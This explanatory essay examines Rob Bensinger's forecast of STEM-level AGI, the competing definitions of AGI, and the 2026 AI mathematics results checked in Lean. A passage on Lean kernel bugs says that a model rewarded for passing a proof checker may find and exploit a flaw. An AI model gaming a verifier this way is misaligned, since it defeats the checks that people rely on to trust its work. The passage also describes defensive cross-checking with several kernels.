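# STEM-level artificial general intelligence: whether it could arrive within five to fifteen years, and whether it would come as a sudden jump

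## The claim and the two questions inside it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can handle the whole range of intellectual work people do, rather than just one game or one kind of image. People disagree about what qualifies, and some already apply the term to existing systems. STEM-level AGI (from science, technology, engineering and mathematics) is a narrower term for AI at least as scientifically productive as a human scientist who makes varied, original contributions to a hard science. Rob Bensinger, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI smarter than people, used the term in an April 2023 forecast of its arrival. He wrote that the wait was probably not 50 or 150 years and "could well be 5 years or 15".

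Most of the argument since then has been about large language models. A language model is a network of adjustable numbers. In training, software repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the network predicts the next word in an enormous body of text, and developers then usually train it further on answers that people or programs have scored. Training uses compute, which means raw calculation and the chips that do it. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The best-known model when Bensinger wrote was GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the month before. He did not count it as STEM-level. In a follow-up that May, *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, Bensinger (2023) said he was not confident either way about whether models of that family would become good scientists.

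### What the forecast commits its author to

The forecast is the fifth of ten points in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, an essay in which Bensinger explains why he expects advanced AI to end in catastrophe. It is one sentence long, and its two halves differ in strength. "Probably not 50 or 150 years" puts more than half of his probability on less than fifty years. "Could well be 5 years or 15" means only that neither wait would astonish him. He gives no probability for any particular year and no median forecast, the date by which he thinks AGI is equally likely to have arrived or not. Somebody with a median of either 2033 or 2050 could have written the same sentence. If STEM-level AGI hasn't arrived by 2039, that therefore won't refute Bensinger, though it should lower people's confidence in his forecast.

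Five to fifteen years from April 2023 is 2028 to 2038. Someone who makes the same claim in December 2026 means 2031 to 2041. The difference matters for early dates, because a trend that points to 2029 is inside the first window but before the second. Later sections use both windows.

Bensinger's original sentence also leaves open whether it dates the invention of STEM-level AGI or the first working system. His follow-up defines the "invention" as the first moment when a developer correctly recognises that it could build a working system within a year, so the invention can come up to a year before the system itself. That gap matters little over fifteen years, but a year is a fifth of the five-year estimate.

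Bensinger deliberately offers little public argument for "5 years or 15", only pointing to the field's recent progress and quoting a colleague. He does not think the date matters much, because he would call AGI the largest single risk people face even if it were fifty years away (at two hundred years he would become optimistic). He also thinks that arguing publicly about dates forces people to describe routes to AGI, and that good descriptions could help somebody get there sooner. Anyone quoting the forecast should include his caveat that predicting when a technology will arrive is very difficult, perhaps close to impossible until it is nearly here, and that reasonable people can disagree a lot.

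### The barriers nobody could name

The colleague is Nate Soares, also of MIRI, and the passage comes from Soares (2021), *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Joe Carlsmith, then a senior research analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had written a long report on AI risk. Soares explained why he thought the report was far too hopeful, and Carlsmith answered him line by line.

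Soares observed that fifteen years earlier, everyone said AGI was far off because AI couldn't recognise ordinary images, play Go or StarCraft, write simple programs, or resolve Winograd schemas, which are sentences where only common sense settles what a pronoun refers to. By 2021 AI could do basically all of these things. He said the remaining gap between AI and AGI was "made mostly of intangibles". People could say that AI did not program *well*, or did not really prove theorems, but he thought a machine that did those things properly would already be very close to full AGI. He described himself as being in the second-to-last state of knowledge before AGI arrives. He knew of no project that looked close to AGI, but he would not be all that shocked to hear of one. That news might come in twenty years, or ten, or two. If it came in two, he could not protest that other things should have happened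 first, because those things had already happened.

Bensinger's excerpt leaves out Soares's estimate, given a few lines earlier, that the chance of AGI within the next half-century or so was above 80%. Soares had other grounds too. He thought AI had plausibly come further between 1970 and 2021 than it still had to go, and when he tried to set his expectations so that progress would exceed them about as often as it fell short, he ended up expecting a lot of progress. But he conceded that our world looks much like one in which a technology is close and also much like one in which it is a little far off. That is a serious weakness in any argument for a window as near as five to fifteen years, because the observation can shift belief away from "a century" without doing much to help choose between ten years and thirty.

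Carlsmith argued that an obstacle can be large even if people can only describe it vaguely. Engineers can list the hurdles to building a very fast interstellar spacecraft because they understand the fuel and materials well enough to know what would go wrong. He thought people understand AI too poorly to be trusted to recognise a technical hurdle, even when facing one. In brain emulation (copying a working brain into software), he suggested, more than fifty years of good neuroscience may have covered less than half the distance. He also asked whether Soares would have said in advance that image recognition and Go had to come first. If not, it is hard to say what distinguishes them from the many tasks AI could not yet do.

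Soares replied that he did have such hurdles in mind, mainly things the human brain does easily in half a second, like parsing a scene into shapes. He also conceded that he had exaggerated slightly, and ventured that some kinds of theorem proving would come just before the end. This makes his picture testable. If AI learns to program well and prove hard theorems, but years pass without the rest of science following, then the gap was wider than a hair's breadth.

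Carlsmith's most damaging reply concerns the tasks that AI clearly could not do in 2021. I think this reply is the best guide to the dispute.

There were a huge number of tasks that AI could not yet do, and they were all tangible. Soares could set them aside only by assuming that AI would master them all more or less together, once AGI was almost here. Carlsmith asked what supported that assumption. He contrasted it with a forecasting model by Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, in which AI masters short tasks substantially earlier than long ones, so that machines take over human work bit by bit. In her model, each unfinished task is an ordinary hurdle with its own date. Soares's argument about when AGI will arrive therefore depends partly on a belief about how it will arrive.

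### Date and shape

The claim contains two questions. The first is when AI will match a working scientist, and the second is how its ability will change in the years before and after that. Answering one does not settle the other.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "level". A capability threshold is a level of ability that people choose as a marker, and crossing it does not show how fast ability was rising. Carlsmith uses the example of the aeroplane in the exchange with Soares. "Can fly" and "can't fly" differ sharply, yet the first powered planes of 1903 covered only hundreds of feet, and it took time to extend that to the about 1,600 miles of an Atlantic crossing.

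A discontinuity, or sudden jump, is an advance far larger than expected from the earlier trend. Its natural measure is the number of years the same advance would have taken at the earlier rate. Suppose the range of planes had been growing by ten miles a year and the next model added three hundred. That model would be a thirty-year discontinuity, whether or not its range passed a threshold that people cared about.

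Takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, is a third idea that people often confuse with a jump. A takeoff can follow a smooth curve throughout and still last only two years.

Bensinger was much less tentative about whether STEM-level AGI would come as a sudden jump than about his estimate of five to fifteen years. The first of the ten points in the MIRI essay is that STEM-level AGI will probably outperform human scientists immediately or very quickly, and in his follow-up he refers to MIRI's "arguments for discontinuous and rapid AI capability gains". The view that AI will reach this level without a sudden jump comes largely from other people, several of whom wrote to tell him so.

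One commenter on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* went through its ten points and answered the fifth with "Sure", but then denied that there was any special level at which AI suddenly takes off. The commenter predicted that STEM-level AI "will seem somewhat unimpressive" when it arrives, because AI was already writing code and designing experiments, and that people would ask whether it hadn't been able to do science for years.

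Another commenter in the same thread, whom Bensinger addresses as Ryan, thought it plausible that AI would advance through the full range of human reasoning in a few years. But he expected steady progress, because the overall performance of language models had improved fairly steadily from year to year, and he put the probability of a truly sudden jump at only about 5%. Bensinger replied that a few years counted as "very soon", by which he meant anything from no time to a few years, as opposed to decades.

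That clarification makes the claim easier to defend but less informative, since smooth progress could satisfy it. This did not bother Bensinger, because two and a half years of working with such systems would barely change his estimate of the danger, though six years might. It bothered Ryan a good deal. He argued that progress everyone can watch for several years is hugely different from a leap within a month for anyone planning safety research.

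The gradualist both men had in mind was Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. A footnote to the MIRI essay describes him as betting on "a bunch of decades" between GPT-4 and human-level science, with superintelligence following soon after. Ryan instead understood Christiano's median for something on the scale of a Dyson sphere (a shell of collectors around a star) to be 20 years, with about a 15% chance within seven, though he said Christiano had not necessarily endorsed this account. Human-level science would presumably come first, so on those numbers Christiano did not expect a long wait for it.

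Taking "soon" to mean within about fifteen years, the positions fall out like this:

| | Jump | No jump |
|---|---|---|
| **Soon** | Rob Bensinger | The commenter who answered "Sure" |
| **Late** | Nobody in this exchange | Paul Christiano, as Bensinger read him in 2023 |

The empty cell represents a coherent position. Someone could think that AI lacks a key insight, that the insight is decades away, and that AI's abilities will jump once somebody has it.

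Since 2023, MIRI has published a new statement on timing, and Christiano may have changed his view of how gradual takeoff will be. MIRI's *The Problem*, from 2025, says its writers would be uncomfortable ruling out AI "more capable than any human" within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. That is a higher bar than matching one productive scientist, and the date is nearer, but again there is no probability. A commenter under *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026* reports a recent conversation in which Christiano gave only a 40% chance that takeoff will be slow by his own definition. This is one person's recollection, so it deserves modest weight. If it is accurate, the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff now thinks a slow one is less likely than not.

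To turn Bensinger's sentence into a checkable forecast, a forecaster has to define the threshold, measure current systems against it, and project a date from the trend. The forecaster then has to adjust that date for deliberate slowdowns and limits on money, chips and power, and compare it with survey results and other forecasts. Judging whether the arrival would be sudden requires separate evidence about how often AI ability has jumped in the past and whether AI that does science would speed up its own improvement. Finally, the forecaster has to work out how anyone would know that the threshold had been crossed.

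## Setting the threshold

The forecast can be checked only if someone can tell whether a machine is STEM-level. In the spring of 2023, Bensinger defined the term in three ways, each easier to test than the one before. Some machines would meet one definition but not another.

### From mental machinery to finished science

Bensinger started from the observation that human brains can do astrophysics and category theory (a very abstract branch of mathematics), although evolution never selected anyone for either. He calls whatever makes this possible general intelligence. In MIRI's April essay he contrasts it with AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. AlphaGo reasons extremely well, but only about sequences of positions on a Go board, whereas a scientist has to reason about sequences of states of the physical world.

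His first definition follows from that contrast. STEM-level AGI has "the basic mental machinery" for reasoning about every hard science roughly as well as a person can. The definition concerns capacity rather than knowledge, so a STEM-level system might be useless at physics because it had never studied the subject, as many intelligent people are.

Nobody knows what the machinery is, as Bensinger conceded in a footnote to *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*. Somebody could argue that GPT-4 already had it, in the way that the mathematician John von Neumann, as a small child, already had whatever would grow into his adult mind. Bensinger disagreed, but he could only point to a general impression of how different GPT-4's output looked from that of top scientists. So he proposed replacing the threshold with AI that matches smart human performance in one particular hard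 science, across all the scientific work people do in that field. In the April essay, this had been just one example of work that people would automate only once they had STEM-level AGI. Another was open-heart surgery in a messy, non-standard operating theatre. He suspected that a narrow machine could do either job in principle, but he very strongly expected people to build general reasoners first.

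The second definition is much easier to apply, because chemists can write down what chemists do. Read literally, it is also too strict, since no single chemist does all the work of chemistry. Bensinger said in the comments that he did not mean to require an AI with no gaps, and gave his third definition, the comparison with a productive scientist. The scientist's field must require a good understanding of the physical world. He had in mind applying abstract theories to real phenomena, designing technology and physical experiments, operating equipment, and having important new ideas that turn out to be true. The AI must be "fully doing science", but it need not reach Nobel Prize standard.

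Moving from machinery to productivity raises the threshold considerably. When a commenter asked whether a human being counts as STEM-level, Bensinger said that he tends to think so. Top scientists belong to the same species as everyone else, so they can hardly have been born with complicated machinery that other people lack. Most people therefore qualify under the first definition, including those who have never passed a science exam, but very few qualify under the third. An AI that reasoned like an ordinary adult would meet the first definition and fall far short of the third.

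### Which human, and with what hands

One commenter called "STEM-level" a type error, because "STEM is not a level, it is a domain", and asked whether Bensinger meant high-school level, doctoral level, or all of humanity at a hundred times the speed. Another asked whether the comparison was with one person or with everybody, and, if one person, whether at the 50th percentile or the 99.999th.

Bensinger tentatively suggested that the right comparison might be the top 5% of Americans with STEM doctorates. He guessed that Americans with STEM doctorates might be the top 1% of Americans in STEM ability, which would put the threshold at the top 0.05%, or one American in 2,000. He put question marks after both the 5% and the 1%, but he did answer the charge of a type error by specifying a level.

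A commenter also asked whether the definition included the robotics needed to run experiments and use physical tools, and Bensinger said he wanted it to. This is a large addition, because "mental machinery" doesn't cover physical abilities. It also fits poorly with the comparison to a productive scientist, since many highly productive physicists are theorists who never run experiments. An AI that matched such a theorist's research output would satisfy the main clause of the third definition but fail part of the list that follows it.

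He also tried a test based on whether a mind could eventually build a superintelligence. He thinks a million chimpanzees with billions of years to work would never do it unless selection altered their minds along the way, while top human scientists would, given enough time. He would mostly be happy to call an AI STEM-level if it too would get there eventually, with enough time, data and infrastructure. This conveys the size of the gap he has in mind, but nobody can run the test, and he says that passing it is not necessary and probably not strictly sufficient.

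Bensinger also doesn't specify cost, scale, or the period over which to measure productivity. Suppose 10,000 copies of a model, running for a year at a cost of a billion dollars, produce as much good chemistry as one chemist. They would arguably pass his test, although no employer would choose them over the chemist. Aguilera Briones (2026) argues more generally in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three choices unspecified: which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort.

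A forecaster who wants a verdict that others can check therefore has to specify the details of the test. One reasonable test gives the system a fixed budget and a year to carry out whole projects in a single physical science, from question to result, including the experiments. Specialists then compare its results with those of researchers in the top 5% of the field, without knowing which came from a machine. Two years or the top 10% would also be fine, as long as the forecaster states the choice before seeing the results. The judges may have to wait to reach a verdict, since it can take years to learn whether an important new idea is true.

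### When the invention happens

Bensinger dates STEM-level AGI from its "invention", the moment when a developer correctly sees that a working system is at most a year away, rather than from the first demonstration or release. He calls a system "early" if somebody builds it within five years of that moment, and he counts his forecasts of catastrophe from the same point. The rule makes sense for his purpose because he cares about how long people have to react, and that time starts when somebody is able to build the system.

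This rule makes the forecast hard to score, because the event is a correct belief inside a company, and outsiders may not hear of it until much later. Mistaken confidence doesn't count, so even the developer can't be sure of the date until a system works. If a developer sees that it could build a STEM-level system but chooses not to, the invention has still happened. A developer might also train such a system without expecting to, in which case the invention happens only when somebody notices what the system can do.

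This can change the verdict near either end of the window, which runs from April 2028 to April 2038, five to fifteen years after April 2023. If the first working system appears in January 2029, it falls inside the window, but its developer may have seen how to build it in January 2028, slightly too early for "5 years". A system that first works in January 2039 misses the window, even if it was invented in January 2038, which is within it. Trends in AI ability predict working systems, so it is simplest to forecast the first working system and allow for up to a year's difference when comparing the result with Bensinger's sentence.

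### Other people's yardsticks

Very few forecasters use Bensinger's threshold. Expert surveys ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task, from plumbing to physics, better and more cheaply than human workers. *agi (disambiguation)*, an essay on the history of the term, describes an older, related measure, the employment test. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed measuring progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. That test can give an arrival date only once somebody picks a cut-off. OpenAI in effect picks "most" by defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

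Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, avoids the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI". In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* he describes a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, able to work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. It has no body but can control laboratory equipment and robots through a computer. Amodei sets a higher threshold for reasoning than Bensinger, who explicitly does not require his AI to be of Nobel standard.

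*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaced the single threshold with a series of levels. A system is "Competent" if it performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th and "Virtuoso" at the 99th. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the paper lists "Focus on Potential, not Deployment" among its principles, so a system can qualify before it is deployed. Physical ability adds to a system's generality but is not required. The scheme has many levels of skill but only two of breadth, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to this and proposed five levels of breadth instead.

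Two later schemes draw on the psychology of human intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests ten abilities worth 10% each, including mathematics, working memory, visual processing and speed, and a score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. The tests are deliberately ordinary. One sample physics question asks for the net force on an object moving at constant velocity, which is zero. An AI could score 100% without ever having done original research, since most well-educated adults have never done any. An AI that excelled at chemistry but could not hear could not score above 90%, because hearing is one of the ten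 abilities.

The total also depends on how the scores are combined. An ordinary average lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. *Coherence based measure of AGI* instead uses generalised means, which raise each score to a power *p*, average the results and take the *p*-th root. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, weak scores count for more, and when *p* is zero or below, a single score of zero makes the total zero. Combining the results over a range of *p* puts GPT-5 at about 24%, compared with 58% for the ordinary average in the same calculation.

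Google DeepMind's newer scheme gives no total score. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose plotting a system's position on ten mental faculties against a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They want private test questions and an independent third party to check both the questions and the results, which makes theirs the most careful answer to who should judge. But their human sample does not reach high enough for Bensinger's purpose. If one American in 2,000 is at the level he means, as he guesses, a random sample of 1,000 American adults would more likely than not include nobody at that level. Burnell and colleagues also leave creativity out as a separate faculty, because it is hard to isolate and people disagree about what makes an output good, but original contributions are what Bensinger's third definition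 counts.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, sets its thresholds with checklists of tasks, none of which involves original research. Its question on "weakly general" AI requires one system that can pass a fairly easy Turing test (convincing judges in conversation that it is human), solve Winograd schemas, do well on the math section of an American college entrance exam, and learn to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Its question on the first general AI system requires passing a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to expose the machine, solving exam and programming problems, and assembling a model car from written instructions.

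AI companies and forecasters often use narrower milestones. OpenAI's is an automated AI researcher that would carry out large research projects on its own. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses an automated coder, which would take over the coding work of an AI company. In 2026, Ajeya Cotra proposed a much broader milestone in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. It is a self-sufficient AI population, which could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. This would require robots, mines, chip factories and power stations, with AI systems already working in them. Cotra chose such a concrete milestone because people interpret phrases like "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" very differently without noticing that they disagree.

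| Yardstick | Field covered | Human comparator | Autonomy | Physical work | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM-level AGI, third definition | A hard science of the physical world | A productive scientist, perhaps in the top 5% of STEM doctorates | Implied by "fully doing science" | Yes, experiments and equipment | Nobody named |
| HLMI | Every task | Human workers, on quality and cost | Unaided | Yes | Each survey respondent |
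| Powerful AI | Most relevant fields | Nobel laureates | Hours to weeks alone | Through a computer | Nobody named |
| DeepMind's "Competent" level | Wide range of non-physical tasks | Median skilled adult | Not required | Not required | Future benchmarks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten mental abilities | Well-educated adult | Not required | No | Anyone who runs the tests |
| Burnell and colleagues | Ten mental faculties | Representative adults with secondary education | Not scored separately | Some control of movement | An independent third party |
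| Metaculus, weakly general | Conversation, common sense, school mathematics, one game | Varies by test | One system, unaided | No | Metaculus |
| Metaculus, general | Conversation, exams, programming, assembly | Varies by test | One system, unaided | Yes, a model car | Metaculus |
| Automated AI researcher | AI research | AI researchers | Large projects alone | No | OpenAI |
| Automated coder | Coding at an AI company | The company's programmers | Full | No | Nobody named |
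| Self-sufficient AI population | Everything AI needs to survive and multiply | None | Total | Yes, all of industry | Nobody named |

### One machine, many verdicts

A hypothetical system can prove new theorems and write research code as well as strong professionals do, for weeks at a time without help. It cannot run a laboratory, either with robot hands or through a computer connection, and nobody has tested it on anything else.

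| Yardstick | Verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental machinery for all hard sciences | Unclear | Theorems and code may not involve reasoning about the physical world |
| All the work of one hard science | Fails in chemistry, arguably passes in mathematics | Whether mathematics counts as a hard science |
| Productive as a scientist | Fails | No physical science and no experiments |
| HLMI | Fails | One missing task is enough |
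| Powerful AI | Fails | It cannot use laboratory equipment remotely |
| DeepMind's "Competent" level | Unclear | The laboratory doesn't matter, but other mental tasks do |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Unclear | Mathematics is only 10% of the score |
| Burnell and colleagues | Unclear | Most of the ten faculties are untested |
| Metaculus, weakly general | Unclear | None of the tests involves research |
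| Metaculus, general | Probably fails | The model car |
| Automated AI researcher | Probably passes | AI experiments run on computers |
| Automated coder | Probably passes | Research code is most of the job |
| Self-sufficient AI population | Fails | It cannot maintain its own hardware |

The machine probably passes the two milestones that concern AI companies, for much the same reason. AI research is an experimental science, but its experiments run on computers, so a system with no hands and no knowledge of chemistry could still do most of it. AI could therefore automate AI research before it is STEM-level by Bensinger's third definition. A forecaster who treats the two as the same will predict STEM-level AI too early, unless automated AI research quickly leads to it.

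The second row shows why Bensinger's later wording was an improvement. A generous judge could choose mathematics as the "one hard science", although it needs no laboratory work. The later wording excludes mathematics by adding that the science must require a good understanding of the physical world.

It also matters why the machine can't run a laboratory. If it lacks only limbs, human technicians could carry out its instructions, much as they do for many senior scientists. Bensinger writes in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, while discussing danger rather than definitions, that people who do physical work for an AI are in effect its limbs. By that reasoning, a system that could plan an experiment, direct the technicians and work out why earlier attempts had failed would be running the laboratory. A system that didn't know what to tell the technicians couldn't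 run one even with robot arms.

### The choices that move the date

Whether the threshold includes physical work probably affects the date most. A threshold that includes robot hands can't be met until robotics is good enough as well as reasoning, and Cotra's also depends on factories. If technicians may do the physical work, most of that delay disappears and the forecast is mainly about reasoning. Bensinger doesn't say in his answer about experiments whether technicians would be allowed, so anyone who uses his threshold should give two dates, one with technicians and one without.

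The breadth of the threshold matters almost as much. "Every" task is a far harder standard than "most" because the date then depends on the slowest task. Two wordings that both amount to "everything" can also produce very different answers. Aguilera Briones cites an expert survey with a median date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Both forecasts are now out of date, but the 69-year gap is still instructive because a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job.

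A party with money at stake should not choose the judge. *agi (disambiguation)* recounts a report in The Information that a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as systems able to reach $100 billion in profits. A court could apply that test, but its result would reveal very little about science. Aguilera Briones argues that a definition is not false just because its author profits from it, though it becomes less fit as a public standard, like a safety rule written by the firm that must obey it.

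The choice of percentile matters more if progress is steady than if it is sudden. If AI passes through the human range quickly, as Bensinger expects, machines will overtake the median holder of a doctorate and the top 5% within months of each other, so it matters little which he means. With steady progress, years could separate the two, so a gradualist has to specify the percentile to give a meaningful date.

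## Measuring current systems against a working scientist

Over a working year, a chemist chooses a problem, works out what theory predicts, writes code and analyses data, designs experiments, operates the equipment, and decides whether to believe her results and defends them to other chemists. Bensinger's third definition of STEM-level AGI, the comparison with a productive scientist, covers all six tasks. AI systems in late 2026 do some of them better than nearly any human and can barely start others. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness, and averaging performance over the six tasks would hide it.

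Both AI's scientific abilities and the evidence for them are uneven. A computer can check a proof in hours, while chemists may need years to agree that a new idea was important. Developers can also train a model on huge numbers of problems that a program marks automatically, so AI tends to be strongest at the tasks that are easiest to measure. Taken together, the published scores therefore overstate how well AI can do a scientist's whole job.

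### Set problems and open problems

FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Epoch corrected errors and cut the set from 50 problems to 43 between the two tests, so the scores aren't exactly comparable, but the corrections can't explain most of the rise.

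A high benchmark score can still mean less than it appears to. If the test problems or their solutions were in the training text, a model can answer from memory, and even its developer may not know that it did. Test problems also give the model an advantage that a working scientist rarely has, because someone has already established that each problem has an answer that can be found.

Open problems have no known solutions that could have leaked into an AI's training data. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of them, some deep and some merely neglected. Epoch tried AI on 68 of these problems with a fixed budget, and the AI solved two, or 3%, compared with 97.6% on problems with known answers.

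Google DeepMind announced autonomous proofs of nine Erdős problems in May 2026, according to the list of milestones kept by the makers of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check line by line. A list of successes means little without the number of attempts, so Epoch's test, which also counts failures, is more informative. But the test is biased too, because its fixed budget rules out the enormous efforts behind the most famous results of 2026. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that on 1 September OpenAI applied a powerful model and millions of dollars' worth of computing to a group of problems. A week later the company announced a solution to one of the best-known problems in mathematics.

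### What a computer-checked proof guarantees

Most of the large mathematical claims of 2026 depend on Lean. Its kernel, a small program, checks each step of a proof against basic logical axioms, so a false argument fails however fluently it is written. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts this literal method with the fuzzy, statistical workings of a language model.

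In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who specialises in Lean proofs, explains that people still have to ask four questions about any Lean proof written by an AI. Does the formal statement mean the same as the English one? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement rather than a different one? Did Lean's kernel work properly?

It is easy to misstate a theorem in Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Checking a statement can also take a lot of work. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. The definitions its statement depends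 on fill about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully.

Compiling can be hard too. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at 13 million lines of Lean that its AI model Claude had written to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He refused to vouch for anything until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

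The kernel can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that let every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 accept a bogus proof of the theorem, short enough to fit in a single screenshot. Lean's developers have since patched it. Such bugs matter more when an AI writes the proof, because a model rewarded for whatever passes the check may stumble on a flaw and exploit it. The usual protection is to check the proof with several kernels written in different programming languages, since they are unlikely to share a bug.

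### OpenAI's manuscripts and prize problems

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that its AI had produced. About 45% came with some Lean code. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three of the papers without code. Of the 290 theorems with code that Buzzard counts, around 38 have code that never even states the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, while the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the same paper. (Buzzard calls that corollary impressive in itself, and OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything.)

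By mid-November nobody had run all four tests systematically on the collection. Buzzard had no reason to think the code would fail them, but 722 is the number of manuscripts, and the number of confirmed new theorems is smaller and unknown. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) nonetheless wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that AI had become remarkably good at proving theorems, with or without Lean. These seven specialists are not easily impressed, and they spend much of the same post worrying that a rush to formalise everything would do lasting damage.

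OpenAI's most famous claim concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They are the subject of one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof from an internal system that a smooth flow can, in finite time, develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the proof as a solution, though one with some controversy.

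Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study from 6 October in which Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team compared the Lean code for this result with the accompanying paper and found that the two do not match. A mathematician who understood both documents would have noticed the mismatch. Hansen thinks the code does contain a genuine solution. OpenAI said its models might have found two distinct proofs, in which case the code verifies a different proof from the one in the paper.

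The September result also allowed an outside force to push the fluid. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result, in which the fluid breaks down without any outside force. Their 79-page paper depended on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Until others can check that certificate, the stronger claim deserves less confidence than the September one.

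OpenAI's next Millennium Prize claim covered half of the Yang–Mills problem. Yang–Mills theory describes three of the four fundamental forces, and the prize requires a proof that the theory is logically sound and that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI announced in October that a model had proved the first half. The proof ran to about a million lines of Lean, and five outside physicists checked that the formal statement at the top corresponded to the problem. They declared themselves satisfied on 10 November. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* notes that the committee did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page ordinary-language version, which OpenAI had not shared.

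Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, called the proof a very important milestone. He also said that it builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. He knows of no such foundation for the other half of the problem, and guessed that it is "pretty far off". If he is right, AI does best when people have already worked out an approach but the remaining work is too long and complicated for them to finish. The Riemann hypothesis is the obvious test of this.

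### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the points where it equals zero) control how the prime numbers are spread. Riemann thought that all the zeros lie on a single straight line, apart from some that mathematicians already understand. Large parts of number theory depend on assuming a more general version of the hypothesis.

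On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis and a generalised version of it. He published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, but no conventional paper.

Checking the proof took about a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), the maintainers of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, went through Buzzard's four questions and declared full confidence in the proof. There was little doubt about the formal statement of the hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had added it to Mathlib more than a year before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have tailored it to Alpöge's argument. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same output, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement.

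Several kernels written in different programming languages then accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. The volunteers also ran the kernels on an inert export of the proof, so that malicious code hidden in the 17 million lines could not interfere with the check.

Other mathematicians repeated the work. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at Waterloo, compiled all 175,187 files himself. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden extra assumption. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also verified the code and told Eisenstadt and Metz, in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, that he had seen at least three more verifications by professional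 mathematicians. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein ran it through six kernels, which all accepted it.

A proof that nobody yet understands can hardly be more secure than this. James Maynard of Oxford put his confidence at 98 or 99%.

Companies choose which successes to announce, and a sceptic could fairly suspect that the famous problems AI had solved were the ones that happened to suit it. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that this suspicion no longer holds, because people had been naming the Riemann hypothesis for decades as the result that would show AI had become dangerously capable. I find this convincing about the problem's difficulty, but it leaves open how many attempts failed and how much of the work a person did.

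### How much of it was Claude

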